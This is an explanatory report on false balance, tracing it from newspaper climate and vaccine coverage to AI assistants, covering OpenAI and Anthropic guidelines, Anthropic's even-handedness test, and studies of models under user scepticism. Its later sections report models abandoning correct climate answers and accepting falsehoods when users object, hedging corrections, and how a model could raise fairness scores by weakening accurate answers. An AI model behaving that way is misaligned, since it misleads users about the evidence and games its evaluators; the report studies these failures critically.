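# False balance in AI assistants: presenting settled factual questions as open debates

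## What false balance is and what it did in news coverage

False balance means presenting two positions as comparably credible when the evidence strongly favours one. The term comes from criticism of journalism, where reporters who routinely quote one source from each side have sometimes done so on questions that scientists consider settled. Critics now make the same complaint about AI assistants, arguing that training them to be neutral and inoffensive leads them to treat established facts as matters of opinion. Researchers have studied false balance in newspapers for more than twenty years, measuring how often it occurred and testing how it affects readers.

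One could answer the question of whether vaccines cause autism by saying that many parents and some researchers believe they can, that health authorities disagree, and that readers should weigh both views for themselves. One could also answer that medical scientists reject the link, that the research which first alleged it was fraudulent, and that some parents remain worried. The second answer matches Goldenberg's summary in *Public Misunderstanding of Science* that scientists have unequivocally rejected the claim about the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and that public fear has outlived the rejection. Both answers mention both camps, and each clause of the first is arguably true. But the first answer gets the proportions wrong, because a reader new to the subject couldn't tell from it that the evidence lies almost entirely on one side.

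*False balance*, from the Association of Health Care Journalists, briefly defines the term as using outliers' voices to contradict the facts for the sake of balance. That definition is slightly too narrow for this report, because the first answer above misleads without quoting an outlier.

False balance differs from sycophancy, which shifts an answer towards what the user seems to want to hear. A sycophantic assistant would encourage a worried parent's suspicions and reassure a paediatrician, while a falsely balanced one would give them both the same two-sided paragraph. False balance also differs from refusal, which gives no picture of the evidence. Honest uncertainty is harder to tell apart from false balance because it also makes an answer sound less sure. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, reviewed 48 experiments and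 distinguished four types of uncertainty, including technical uncertainty (such as the error range around an estimate) and consensus uncertainty (disagreement among experts). A climate scientist who gives a range for future warming is being honest about technical uncertainty, but a reporter who pairs that scientist with someone who denies the warming suggests a disagreement among experts that hardly exists.

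### Which questions deserve two sides

A settled question is a factual question on which the evidence is strong and nearly all relevant experts agree. An open empirical question also has a factual answer, but the evidence has not yet shown what it is. For example, Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, reproduces a poll of leading US economists in which 38% agreed that a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, 36% disagreed and 27% were uncertain. An article that gave the two sides equal space would accurately reflect expert opinion on that question.

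People who agree on the facts can still disagree on a value question because they weigh aims or principles differently. Whether a state should make childhood vaccination compulsory is largely a value question, because it requires weighing parents' choice against the protection of other people's children.

Many of the questions people ask mix settled facts with open disagreements. In the same poll, 93% of the economists agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than policies such as fuel-economy standards for cars. A good answer to "should we tax carbon?" would report that agreement without weakening it, but treat who should bear the cost and how much the future is worth as open questions. *The False Objectivity of "Balance"* (2005), by climate scientists writing for RealClimate, similarly argued that equal coverage may suit politics, but that giving climate contrarians equal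 time made as much sense as giving the Flat Earth Society an equal say with NASA in designing a satellite. People also disagree about who has the authority to call a question settled.

### How often newspapers did it

The best-known count comes from *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004). The researchers searched four leading US newspapers (the *Wall Street Journal*, *Los Angeles Times*, *New York Times* and *Washington Post*) for news stories on global warming from 1988 to 2002, and sampled 636 of 3,543 stories, leaving out letters and opinion columns. Of 340 stories that dealt with causes, 52.65% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural fluctuation alone could explain it. Another 35.29% reported both views but emphasized the human contribution, an approach the researchers judged closest to the position of the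 Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

In 1988 and 1989 the great majority of coverage emphasised the human role in climate change. Balance became the norm in 1990, when the subject turned political and a small group of sceptics became regular sources, and it stayed the norm while the scientific case grew stronger. Boykoff and Boykoff trace the habit to ordinary newsroom conditions, in which a reporter without the time or training to check a claim can quote its opponent instead. Coverage of the vaccine scare fits this explanation. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, science and health reporters handled most of the early coverage of Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper and kept it in context; the scare grew only from 2001. Interested parties could also exploit the norm. In 1998 a plan by industry opponents of climate action leaked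 to the press. They proposed to train sympathetic scientists in public relations and to measure success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

A second figure from the 2004 paper deserves less weight. Of 367 stories about what to do, 78.20% gave roughly equal attention to options ranging from cautious to urgent and from voluntary to mandatory. Boykoff and Boykoff counted this as bias too, reasoning that scientists agreed immediate and mandatory action was needed. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008), a blog post that accepts the finding about causes, objects that the paper conflates scientific findings with judgments about what ought to be done. The objection is sound, because how strict a climate policy should be is largely a value question, and a newspaper that airs several answers to it has not misreported the science.

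An earlier post on the same blog, Inkstain's *The Media and Climate Change* (2005), argues instead that surveys had repeatedly shown Americans accepted the scientific consensus on greenhouse gases, regardless of what newspapers printed. Koehler cites later polls in which a substantial part of the public did not believe in man-made warming. Neither observation settles how the coverage affected people's beliefs, because counting articles doesn't measure their effect on readers.

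False balance later declined steeply, at least in coverage of climate change. In *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021) sampled 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They found 150 cases of false balance among the 2,662 articles that had a bearing on the causes of climate change.

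| Treatment of human causes | Four US newspapers, 1988–2002 (340 articles) | 17 newspapers in five countries, 2005–2019 (2,662 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Human role alone or dominant | 41% | 90% |
| Roughly equal weight to both views | 53% | 6% |
| Doubt dominant | 6% | 4% |

The two columns are not strictly comparable. The recount omits the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, and it includes letters and editorials, whose writers need not follow any norm of balance. Its "accurate" class also includes stories that simply assume human causes, such as a *New York Times* report on a Senate bill to cap emissions. But the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* appear in both samples, and based on the published percentages, about 24 of their 401 articles, or 6%, were falsely balanced. Differences in coding probably don't explain a fall that large.

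Accuracy was lowest in 2010, after the theft of climate scientists' emails at the University of East Anglia, when 82% of articles reflected the consensus. It was highest in 2015, at 96%. False balance peaked at 10.2% of articles in 2011 and was lowest in 2015, at 1.1%. Three conservative newspapers were less accurate than the rest, though the differences reached only the 90% confidence level. In two of the three, false balance was less common than playing down or denying human causes outright. At Canada's *National Post*, 9% of articles were falsely balanced and 20% played down or denied human causes. McAllister and colleagues conclude that people should stop making blanket claims that false balance dominates climate coverage. They note that the 2004 paper had been cited 808 times since 2016, often as evidence of present conditions. They also cite Wetts (2020), which found that press releases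 from opponents of climate action received about twice as much US newspaper coverage as those from supporters, so the dispute may have moved from the science to the policy.

### What it did to readers

Experiments can isolate the effect of the format because the researcher decides who reads which version. In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, Dixon and Clarke (2013) randomly assigned 327 people to read claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, claims against it only, claims for it only, or unrelated information. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to believe that experts were divided. In the statistical analysis, the balanced article appeared to reduce certainty by giving readers the impression that experts disagreed. In a companion experiment with 320 undergraduates, *The effect of falsely balanced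 reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013), those who read the balanced article were also less likely to say they would vaccinate their future children. The students reported this intention shortly after reading one article, and it may not last until they have children.

These participants had little besides the article to go on, so perhaps they needed only better information. Koehler tested this in his second study by showing each participant an economic statement and a table with the exact percentage of a panel of experts who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Some participants also saw two short comments, one from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who did not, with labels that made clear how the comments had been selected. The comments gave no further information about how many experts held each view. Yet among the 393 participants in the analysis, those who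 read the comments perceived less agreement, mainly on the statements where agreement was overwhelming. They were also less inclined to think such agreement sufficient to guide government policy. Showing the table before or after the comments made no difference to perceived agreement.

Three earlier experiments with film reviews showed the same pattern. Some participants saw only a tally of critics' verdicts, while others also saw the most positive and most negative excerpts. Those who saw the excerpts distinguished less sharply between acclaimed and mediocre films. The effects were small to moderate (0.29 to 0.59 standard deviations), and the largest came when participants had to rate each excerpt and so could not skip it. Koehler had removed the films' titles, and few participants were likely to feel strongly about the economic statements, so his studies don't show what happens when people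 already hold firm opinions on a subject.

Climate change is one such subject. Imundo (2021), working with the psychologist David Rapp, ran three experiments in which contrarian views lowered perceived expert consensus even when the consensus view appeared alongside them, regardless of the contrarian's expertise. Weight-of-evidence statements, which tell readers how much evidence or expert agreement supports each position, did help. According to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting*, participants who read a statement of the broader consensus gave less weight to the deniers. *The influence of weight of evidence strategies on audience perceptions* (2016) also reports that such statements removed some of the uncertainty that conflicting claims create. They seem to help only partly, however. The comments still swayed Koehler's readers, who had the most precise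 statement possible, and he cites research in which vaguer wording, such as a remark that one expert belongs to a minority, also left part of the effect in place.

Newer evidence suggests that false balance does not always distort belief. *Trump Lies, Truth Dies?* (Jenkins and Gomez, 2024) reports survey experiments on voter fraud run shortly before and after the 2020 US presidential election. Falsely balanced reports had largely no effect on what participants believed, though the result varied somewhat by party. Explicit correction by the journalist reduced belief in fraud among both Democrats and Republicans before the election, but it stopped working for Republicans afterwards. Koehler's review of earlier work also includes mixed results. In one 2004 experiment, quoting a dissenting expert had no reliable effect on perceived certainty.

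These experiments disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Dixon and Clarke, Koehler, and Imundo all found that false balance changed how much agreement readers perceived among experts. Jenkins and Gomez measured belief about a charged partisan claim. Most people had already heard about it from their own side, so one more article could change little. The safest reading is that false balance reliably obscures how much experts agree, and that this changes readers' own beliefs mainly when they have no strong prior commitment.

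### Why a reasonable reader can be misled

Terzian (2025) argues in *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* that when listeners hear two people disagree, it is often rational for them to conclude that the matter is open, and that the outlet, rather than the audience, is therefore mostly responsible when that conclusion is wrong.

Her main example is a 2018 debate on BBC Radio Cambridgeshire on the question "Is climate change real?". The Green Party campaigner Rupert Read refused to take part opposite a climate change denier, but the station found a replacement and went ahead. Terzian traces the reasoning of a listener with no expertise. The station presents the reality of climate change as disputed, and the listener, who has good reason to trust the BBC, accepts that a dispute exists. He then infers that the evidence has not settled the question and suspends judgement. Each step would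 be sensible if the framing were accurate. For example, it would be sensible to suspend judgement about an unsigned painting after two art historians gave opposite verdicts on it.

A broadcast debate with a climate change denier gives listeners higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about the state of the evidence. Most people rely on such signals because they cannot evaluate climate data themselves. Inviting the denier and staging a debate falsely signal that the denier is credible and that the disagreement is genuine. Terzian adds an argument from the philosophy of language. Listeners assume that speakers include things for a reason. Two contradictory factual claims cannot both be true, so listeners look for a reason why the broadcaster aired both. The obvious ones are that both sides have something worthwhile to contribute or that experts remain divided. The broadcaster may have had another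 purpose, for example to expose the denier as unreliable, but only listeners who already know the science can work that out. Because an outlet can foresee all this, Terzian calls it reckless or negligent, but does not accuse it of deliberate deception.

Invented numbers show how strong the inference can be. Suppose a source gives equal space to two sides on 90% of open questions and on 10% of settled ones, and suppose a reader starts with a 50% belief that some particular question is open. Out of 100 questions about which she feels this way, 50 are open and the source balances 45 of them; 50 are settled and it balances 5. She now reads a balanced article. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence,

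P(open | balanced) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9

Her confidence that the question is open should rise from 50% to 90%. If the article is one of the five, her conclusion is wrong even though her reasoning was sound. Prior knowledge only partly protects a reader. On the same assumptions, someone who began 90% confident that the question was settled would end at 50%.

The result depends on how selective the reader thinks the source is. If the source also balanced 90% of settled questions, and she knew it, she would learn nothing from a balanced article and her belief would not change. Readers are misled most when a source balances out of habit but they think it chooses carefully. This is consistent with Terzian's remark that a prestigious platform gives its guests more credibility than an obscure one.

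Readers who know that 93% of economists agree should not need to infer the state of the field from the layout of an article. Koehler's participants had such a count and still shifted their estimates, so rational inference cannot fully explain the effect. He suggests, among other possible causes, that people don't sufficiently account for how someone selected the comments, and that seeing two opposing comments makes them imagine a field split into two camps, which draws their estimates towards the middle.

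## What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their assistants, and where false balance can enter

Balance became a habit in newspapers because it suited the way reporters work. AI developers instead write down how they want an assistant to handle disagreement, then train it to comply. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish such rules, and in them both companies object to false balance or something close to it. False balance can still enter when developers turn the rules into short instructions, rewards and test scores, because the qualifications about evidence can be lost.

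### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (May 2024) presented the first draft of the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. One of the draft's default behaviours was "Don't try to change anyone's mind", which OpenAI illustrated with a user who believes the Earth is flat. The ideal first reply acknowledges that some people believe this and adds that scientists agree the Earth is roughly a sphere. When the user insists, the ideal reply becomes "Everyone's entitled to their own beliefs, and I'm not here to persuade you!" OpenAI's example of a non-ideal reply declines to endorse the claim and calls it a misconception that contradicts well-established evidence.

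The first reply avoids false balance by including a weight-of-evidence statement. The second retracts nothing, but it treats the shape of the Earth as a matter of personal belief. OpenAI's rule was that in such cases the model should still present the facts while acknowledging that users can believe what they want, and the second reply does only the latter. One could defend the example because the assistant had just given the facts and repeating them would achieve little. But OpenAI intended the draft to guide people working on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people judge a model's answers and training makes the preferred kinds more likely. Someone who took the example literally would mark down a polite, correct statement about the Earth, and might do the same for one about vaccines.

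OpenAI asked for feedback on this principle in particular, saying it raised questions about reinforcing misinformation and about how to determine what is factual. One reader objected that institutions resort to vague both-sidesism when they fear looking biased, and proposed that the model separate empirical claims from value judgments. That would have resolved the flat-Earth case, which involves no value judgment. In February 2025 OpenAI released a revised version with a section called "Seek the truth together", under which models should not steer users with an agenda of their own.

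The October 27, 2025 version is more explicit about evidence. It instructs the assistant to give each perspective attention in proportion to its "acceptance and evidential support", and to answer clearly "without resorting to false neutrality". An assistant that followed both instructions would not give anti-vaccine claims equal space in an answer.

But acceptance and evidence can differ. If 40% of the public but only 1% of the relevant scientists believe a claim, it deserves a large part of the answer when "acceptance" means public acceptance, but only a sentence when it means expert acceptance. Expert acceptance can also lag behind the evidence. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, while Barry Marshall and Robin Warren were gathering evidence that a bacterium was responsible. An assistant that went mainly by acceptance at that time would have given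 too little attention to a correct minority view, which is the opposite error to false balance. The phrase makes most sense if assistants put evidence first and treat expert agreement as a sign of it.

OpenAI also tells the assistant not to try to persuade users, and lets users request one-sided arguments. Neither rule requires false balance. Telling a parent that vaccines do not cause autism is informing them, not persuading them, and a student who asks for a one-sided debate speech knows that it is one-sided. But a model or a human rater could easily take "do not persuade" to mean "do not contradict", which the flat-Earth example seemed to recommend.

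How easily a user can switch off a default depends on the default's level of authority. OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions in five levels: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Users can override a guideline implicitly. For example, asking for a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. They can override a user-level default only by saying so. OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document, so the text is evidence of how the company wants ChatGPT to behave, not of how it does behave.

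OpenAI revised its Model Spec at least twice in 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update that clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This bears on questions such as "why do vaccines cause autism?", where a two-sided reply would present the premise as half true. The newest version, released on October 29 with OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, groups the rules under five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), objectivity remains one of the stronger defaults. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one by guessing what they would like to hear. That rule guards against sycophancy more than against false balance. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz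 (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

### How Anthropic trains Claude to be even-handed

Anthropic aims for even-handedness, which means treating opposing political views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists six ideal behaviours for Claude, including maintaining factual accuracy on any topic and representing multiple perspectives where "there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus". Scientists agree on the cause of recent warming, so the item on multiple perspectives gives Claude no reason to present two sides. But a separate item is to "err on the side of providing balanced information on political questions", whether or not there is a consensus. Climate change is also a political subject, so a model that applied this item to the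 cause of the warming would produce the same kind of coverage that Boykoff and Boykoff counted in newspapers.

Anthropic uses two main methods to get these behaviours. The simpler one is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before every conversation on Claude.ai. Anthropic says this is not foolproof but can make a substantial difference. Developers who build their own products on Claude need not adopt the same standards. In system prompts published in late 2025, Anthropic told Claude to end persuasive pieces with opposing perspectives or empirical disputes, even when it agreed with the position. This is useful in an essay for a carbon tax, where readers should know what opponents would say about the cost, but in an essay on the safety of the measles vaccine it could lead the model to present a discredited claim as a live dispute.

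The second method is character training, in which Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to reward responses that come closer to a set of written traits. Anthropic gives seven examples of traits related to even-handedness, some in use since early 2024. One is sensibly limited to complex issues on which reasonable people can disagree, where Claude is to avoid strong partisan stances. Others have no such limit, including one in which Claude tries to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". This works well for abortion or gun control but badly for a fact that one party accepts more readily than the other, because stating the fact plainly may sound partisan, and the surest way to earn the reward is then to sound less certain. Another trait, which resembles OpenAI's early rule against changing minds, is to present objective data without suggesting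 that people need to change their mindset.

None of the seven traits rewards Claude for saying which side the evidence favours. But they are only examples, and Anthropic says it regularly revises the traits it uses. The published traits could be a source of false balance, but other rewards for honesty and accuracy may well counteract this, so the size of any effect depends on the rest of the training.

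Anthropic addresses false balance most directly in Claude's constitution, its public document on the values and behaviour it wants from Claude. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on contested questions and to be reticent about its own opinions, but says that none of this licenses "false balance". The reticence applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so plainly, even if some people will not welcome it. Anthropic's example is the roundness of the Earth, a fact on which OpenAI's 2024 draft advised its assistant not to press the point.

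In a 2026 post about elections, Anthropic says it still uses two methods that predate the constitution: it trains Claude to be even-handed by rewarding certain traits, then reinforces this with system prompts. Whether Claude avoids false balance therefore depends partly on how well the constitution's limits carry over into the shorter trait descriptions and system prompts.

Pressure to be harmless may also contribute to false balance. *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) reports that an earlier Anthropic assistant often refused to answer controversial questions and gave evasive replies, because the workers who rated its answers had rewarded evasiveness in response to harmful requests. The researchers then set out to train an assistant that was harmless without being evasive. But if a developer penalises refusals and still rewards caution, a model can satisfy both pressures by calling a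 question complex and listing two views, since this looks helpful and offends few people without committing the assistant to an answer.

### What Anthropic's test measures

In November 2025, Anthropic released an automated test of even-handedness, along with its prompts and grading instructions. The test uses pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposing political sides, such as one pair about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Anthropic's technical description, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, covers 1,350 pairs built from nine types of task and 150 topics. Since 9 × 150 = 1,350, each topic probably appears once with each type of task. Some tasks call for advocacy, such as writing a persuasive essay. Others involve identifying research that supports a claim or judging how good the evidence for it is.

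A grader, a language model that scores another model's answers against written criteria, then produces three scores. The main one, even-handedness, measures whether the model helps with both prompts with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score low. The opposing-perspectives score is the percentage of responses that acknowledge the other side through caveats, qualifications or expressions of uncertainty, including sentences with "however" or "although". The refusal score is the percentage in which the model declines to help.

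| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% | 31% or lower | 9% or lower |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% | 34% | near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 31% or lower | 9% or lower |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | 31% | 9% |

These are Anthropic's own figures, and press accounts do not always match them. Articles published before November 24 may carry the old score for Sonnet 4.5 on opposing perspectives, which Anthropic corrected that day from 28% to 35%. Gemini and Grok scored slightly higher than Sonnet 4.5, by margins Anthropic considers too small to matter, although Fortune (2025) reported that the results suggested Sonnet 4.5 outperformed or matched its competitors. The comparison was also uneven, because Anthropic tested its own models with a system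 prompt that asked for even-handedness but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change the results.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. To check its grading, Anthropic had other models grade a subsample. On individual pairs, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 about even-handedness 92% of the time and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed 85% of the time. Across models, the scores from Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.86 for even-handedness and 0.76 for opposing perspectives.

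In a check on 250 prompts, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 disagreed most when grading Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, this was because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not engage with the request, while Sonnet 4.5 failed such pairs. For example, a model asked to argue for a policy might reply only that the issue is complex. Both graders used the same criteria, so the wording alone did not determine whether a vague answer counted as fair. A developer that trained a model against the more lenient grader could teach it that vague neutrality is enough.

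Newer models score close to the maximum. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced even-handedness scores of 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on October 14, 2026. The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run website, found no pair count, grader or margin of error for those scores. It ran its own test of 36 mirror-image pairs, and a judge from outside Anthropic rated Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. With so few pairs, a model that passed 34 could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from about 82% to 98%, so the test neither confirms nor contradicts Anthropic's figure.

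### When the two sides differ in factual support

A test of fairness between political sides can conflict with accuracy. Suppose the test pairs a prompt asking what research supports the claim that human activity is the main cause of recent global warming with a prompt asking the same about natural cycles. An accurate answer to the first would describe several strong lines of evidence, such as the chemical signature of fossil fuels in the carbon dioxide that has built up in the air. An accurate answer to the second would say that little research supports the claim and explain why measurements of the sun's output do not fit it.

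Both answers could be equally long, careful and courteous, but equally strong evidence does not exist for both. A grader that applied the even-handedness criterion literally would therefore mark the pair down. The answer about natural cycles includes a major objection, so it counts as acknowledging the other side, while the answer about human activity may include none. If so, the accurate pair would score 50% for opposing perspectives.

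A model could raise both scores by making the answers worse. It could present a few weak papers on natural cycles as a substantial body of research, and add to the answer on human activity that some scientists remain unconvinced. The two answers would then look equally well supported, and both would contain a caveat, which would earn a score of 100%. That score counts every caveat the same, whether it corrects a false claim or casts doubt on a true one.

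Several things limit the danger. Even-handedness is the primary score, and a model can do well on it without many caveats, since Gemini came first while hedging less often than either Claude model. A sensible grader might also not penalize a difference in evidence that reflects the state of research. Requests for persuasive essays are less of a problem than requests to assess evidence, because a user who wants the best case for one side has not asked which side is right. The effect on a model's overall score also depends on how many of the 1,350 pairs have such unequal support, which outsiders can count because the dataset is public. If the 99% result came from the same set, only about 14 pairs could have failed. If many more pairs than that are lopsided, either the grader accepted honest differences or the models understated them, and the score alone would not show which.

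The test also covers only single replies to short prompts, so it would miss an assistant that states the consensus correctly and then backs away from it when the user objects, as in OpenAI's flat-Earth example.

OpenAI's test of political bias, published in October 2025, handles the invented pair better. It penalises uneven coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". An assistant could therefore report that the evidence on the cause of recent warming points one way without losing marks, provided the grader recognised that the question was settled. But a falsely balanced answer would also escape the penalty, since its coverage is even. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, a press article on the test, argues that despite OpenAI's language about seeking truth, the practical aim was to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. It reports that OpenAI measured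 about 30% less bias in its newest GPT-5 models, and that strongly charged liberal prompts influenced the answers more than conservative ones did. Measured bias could fall because ChatGPT had stopped echoing its users, even if it had become no more willing to tell them where the evidence points.

Anthropic describes its scores as an evaluation and does not mention using them in training. But developers can still shape a model indirectly if they consult the scores when choosing between candidate models or revising a system prompt. A version that hedged on settled questions would look slightly fairer than one that answered them plainly. Developers could remove that incentive by labelling the pairs whose sides differ in factual support and grading those for accuracy instead.

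## What tests show about assistants on settled questions

A direct test of false balance would ask an assistant plain questions about topics such as vaccines or the climate and count the answers that present a rejected claim as a credible alternative. Few researchers have run exactly this test. Most have measured related behavior, usually whether a model repeats a falsehood or gives up a correct answer when the user objects. Anthropic's even-handedness scores compare a model's answers to opposing political prompts, so they don't measure how it answers plain factual questions.

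### Three small models and a sceptical user

Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested for false balance directly, out of concern that a model would soften a settled finding into one view among several as soon as a user expressed doubt. Cheon tested three open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, and collected 135,000 responses, each to a single message. The exact sample size is unclear, because the paper's breakdown of three models by three subjects by 22,500 conditions multiplies to 202,500.

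The questions were either fact items or myth items. Fact items were about a statement the model should assert, such as that human activity is the main cause of warming since 1950. Myth items presented a common contrarian claim as the user's own view, which the model should correct. Cheon wrote each item in five wordings, then varied the attitude the user revealed (neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical) without changing the question. The concerned user served as a control, because a model that changed its answers for anyone with strong feelings would change them for this user too.

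A grader first scored every response from 0 to 3 for false balance and for fidelity to the consensus. False balance stayed near the bottom of the scale and fidelity near the top, whatever the user's attitude. This is some evidence about neutral questions as well, since it means the grader found little false balance even when the user expressed no doubt. But the scale was too coarse to show small changes, so Cheon relied mainly on how often responses used certain kinds of wording, and combined three such rates into one measure:

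false-balance proxy = hedging + false-balance wording − assertion of the consensus

A higher proxy value means an answer is closer to false balance, but the proxy can fall even if the amount of two-sided wording stays the same. In an invented example, the rates of hedging and false-balance wording stay at 0.05 and 0.01 while assertion rises from 0.066 to 0.185. The proxy then drops from −0.006 to −0.125. The separate rates are therefore more informative than the total.

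The two assertion rates in that example are Llama's actual rates on climate for neutral and strongly sceptical users. Llama asserted the consensus almost three times as often to the sceptic, and its hedging and false-balance wording did not detectably change. Qwen's assertion rate rose by 0.054, with a somewhat softer tone, and Mistral's rose by only 0.002. The concerned user made almost no difference to any of the models. Cheon also gave a second judge pairs of Llama's answers to the same item. The judge picked the answer to the sceptic as the more assertive in 63.6% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Cheon concludes that no model retreated into false balance in single turns.

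Vaccines were a partial exception. The table gives the change in Llama's assertion rate when the user was strongly sceptical instead of neutral.

| Llama's answers | Climate | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Fact items | +0.112 | +0.049 |
| Myth items | +0.133 | −0.050 |

Llama rebutted vaccine myths less firmly for the users most likely to believe them, though its answers did not necessarily become more two-sided. In Cheon's statistical analysis, Llama's false-balance proxy fell by 0.046 with each step of scepticism on climate but stayed almost flat on vaccines, where the slope works out at about +0.005. Not every model became less firm on vaccines. Qwen's assertion on fact items rose by nearly the same amount for vaccines (+0.061) as for climate (+0.065).

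Longer conversations produced a different pattern. Cheon ran five-turn conversations in which the user grew more sceptical about climate change and ended with open conspiracy theory. Llama's average assertiveness score barely changed, from 2.63 to 2.54, apparently on the grader's 0–3 scale and so not comparable with the word rates above. But its score fell by 0.38 for statements of fact and rose by 0.50 for rebuttals of myths. Perhaps a myth gives the model a definite error to correct, whereas a plain fact is easier to qualify a little more each time the user objects. Cheon did not test that explanation, and warns that the test had too few items per condition to show how large the asymmetry is, only that it exists.

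Cheon also investigated why the models differed, using probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. The probes were right every time for Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time for Mistral. Cheon's interpretation is that Mistral held steady because it barely detected the scepticism, and that such steadiness is fragile. Mistral did become more assertive over five turns. But the published margins of error are consistent with a sample of only about 50 cases per model, and an attempt to confirm the mechanism by altering Llama's internal activity was inconclusive.

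These models are far smaller than commercial assistants, and Cheon leaves open whether the results carry over. Word counts are also a crude measure, because a confident phrase may be attached to the wrong claim and a hedge may reflect real uncertainty. The study is still good evidence, at least for small models and single questions, that a hint of doubt does not always make a model present both sides.

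### When users object to a correct answer

UNESCO, the United Nations education and science agency, and University College London tested leading models for *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report they presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. The best models answered 88% to 96% of textbook-style climate questions correctly, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). The researchers then disputed correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by posing as experts and citing made-up evidence. All 15 models abandoned some correct answers, and some accepted falsehoods, such as the claim that carbon dioxide is not the chief cause of climate change.

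About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement, but the share of all correct answers lost at that point is smaller. EconoTimes' *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (2026) reports that repeated challenges lowered accuracy by 31 to 35 percentage points. A model that began at 90% would therefore end at 55% to 59%, having lost somewhat more than a third of its correct answers. If eight in ten of those losses came at the first objection, the model would lose roughly three in ten of its correct answers at that point, which is still a high rate when the user has offered no argument.

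UNESCO's experiment measured whether models accepted errors, which is closer to sycophancy than to false balance. When challenged, a model that has said "carbon dioxide is the main driver" might accept the error ("you're right, it isn't") or retreat to false balance ("scientists disagree"). The published figures do not separate these two responses. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) also distinguishes models that abandon an answer they know from models that defer because they never knew it. UNESCO's testers challenged only correct answers, so most of the failures were probably models abandoning answers they knew.

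These results conflict less with Cheon's than they appear to. In Cheon's single-turn test, the user expressed doubt before the model had answered, whereas UNESCO's testers challenged an answer the model had already given. When Cheon let the pressure build over several turns, Llama's statements of fact weakened too.

In another UNESCO task, which bears more directly on false balance, researchers gave the models a scientific claim with some evidence and asked whether the evidence supported or contradicted it. The best models were right only 71% to 77% of the time. An assistant that cannot reliably tell whether evidence supports a claim will sometimes misstate the weight of evidence, however it was trained to handle controversy. Accuracy also varied by language, averaging 88.6% in English and 78.3% in Swahili, according to Global Issues.

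Models can also correct a falsehood so gently that the correction reads like one side of a debate. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), from the University of Washington and other institutions, tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in five languages. It took false statements from a standard set of exam questions and put them into requests for help, such as a student asking for search terms about a false statement. The models pushed back in 65.3% of responses, and 29.4% of responses mixed pushback with affirmation. Gemini mixed the two in 60.1% of its responses. One of the paper's examples of indirect pushback is the phrase "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification", which implies that respectable people still defend the false statement.

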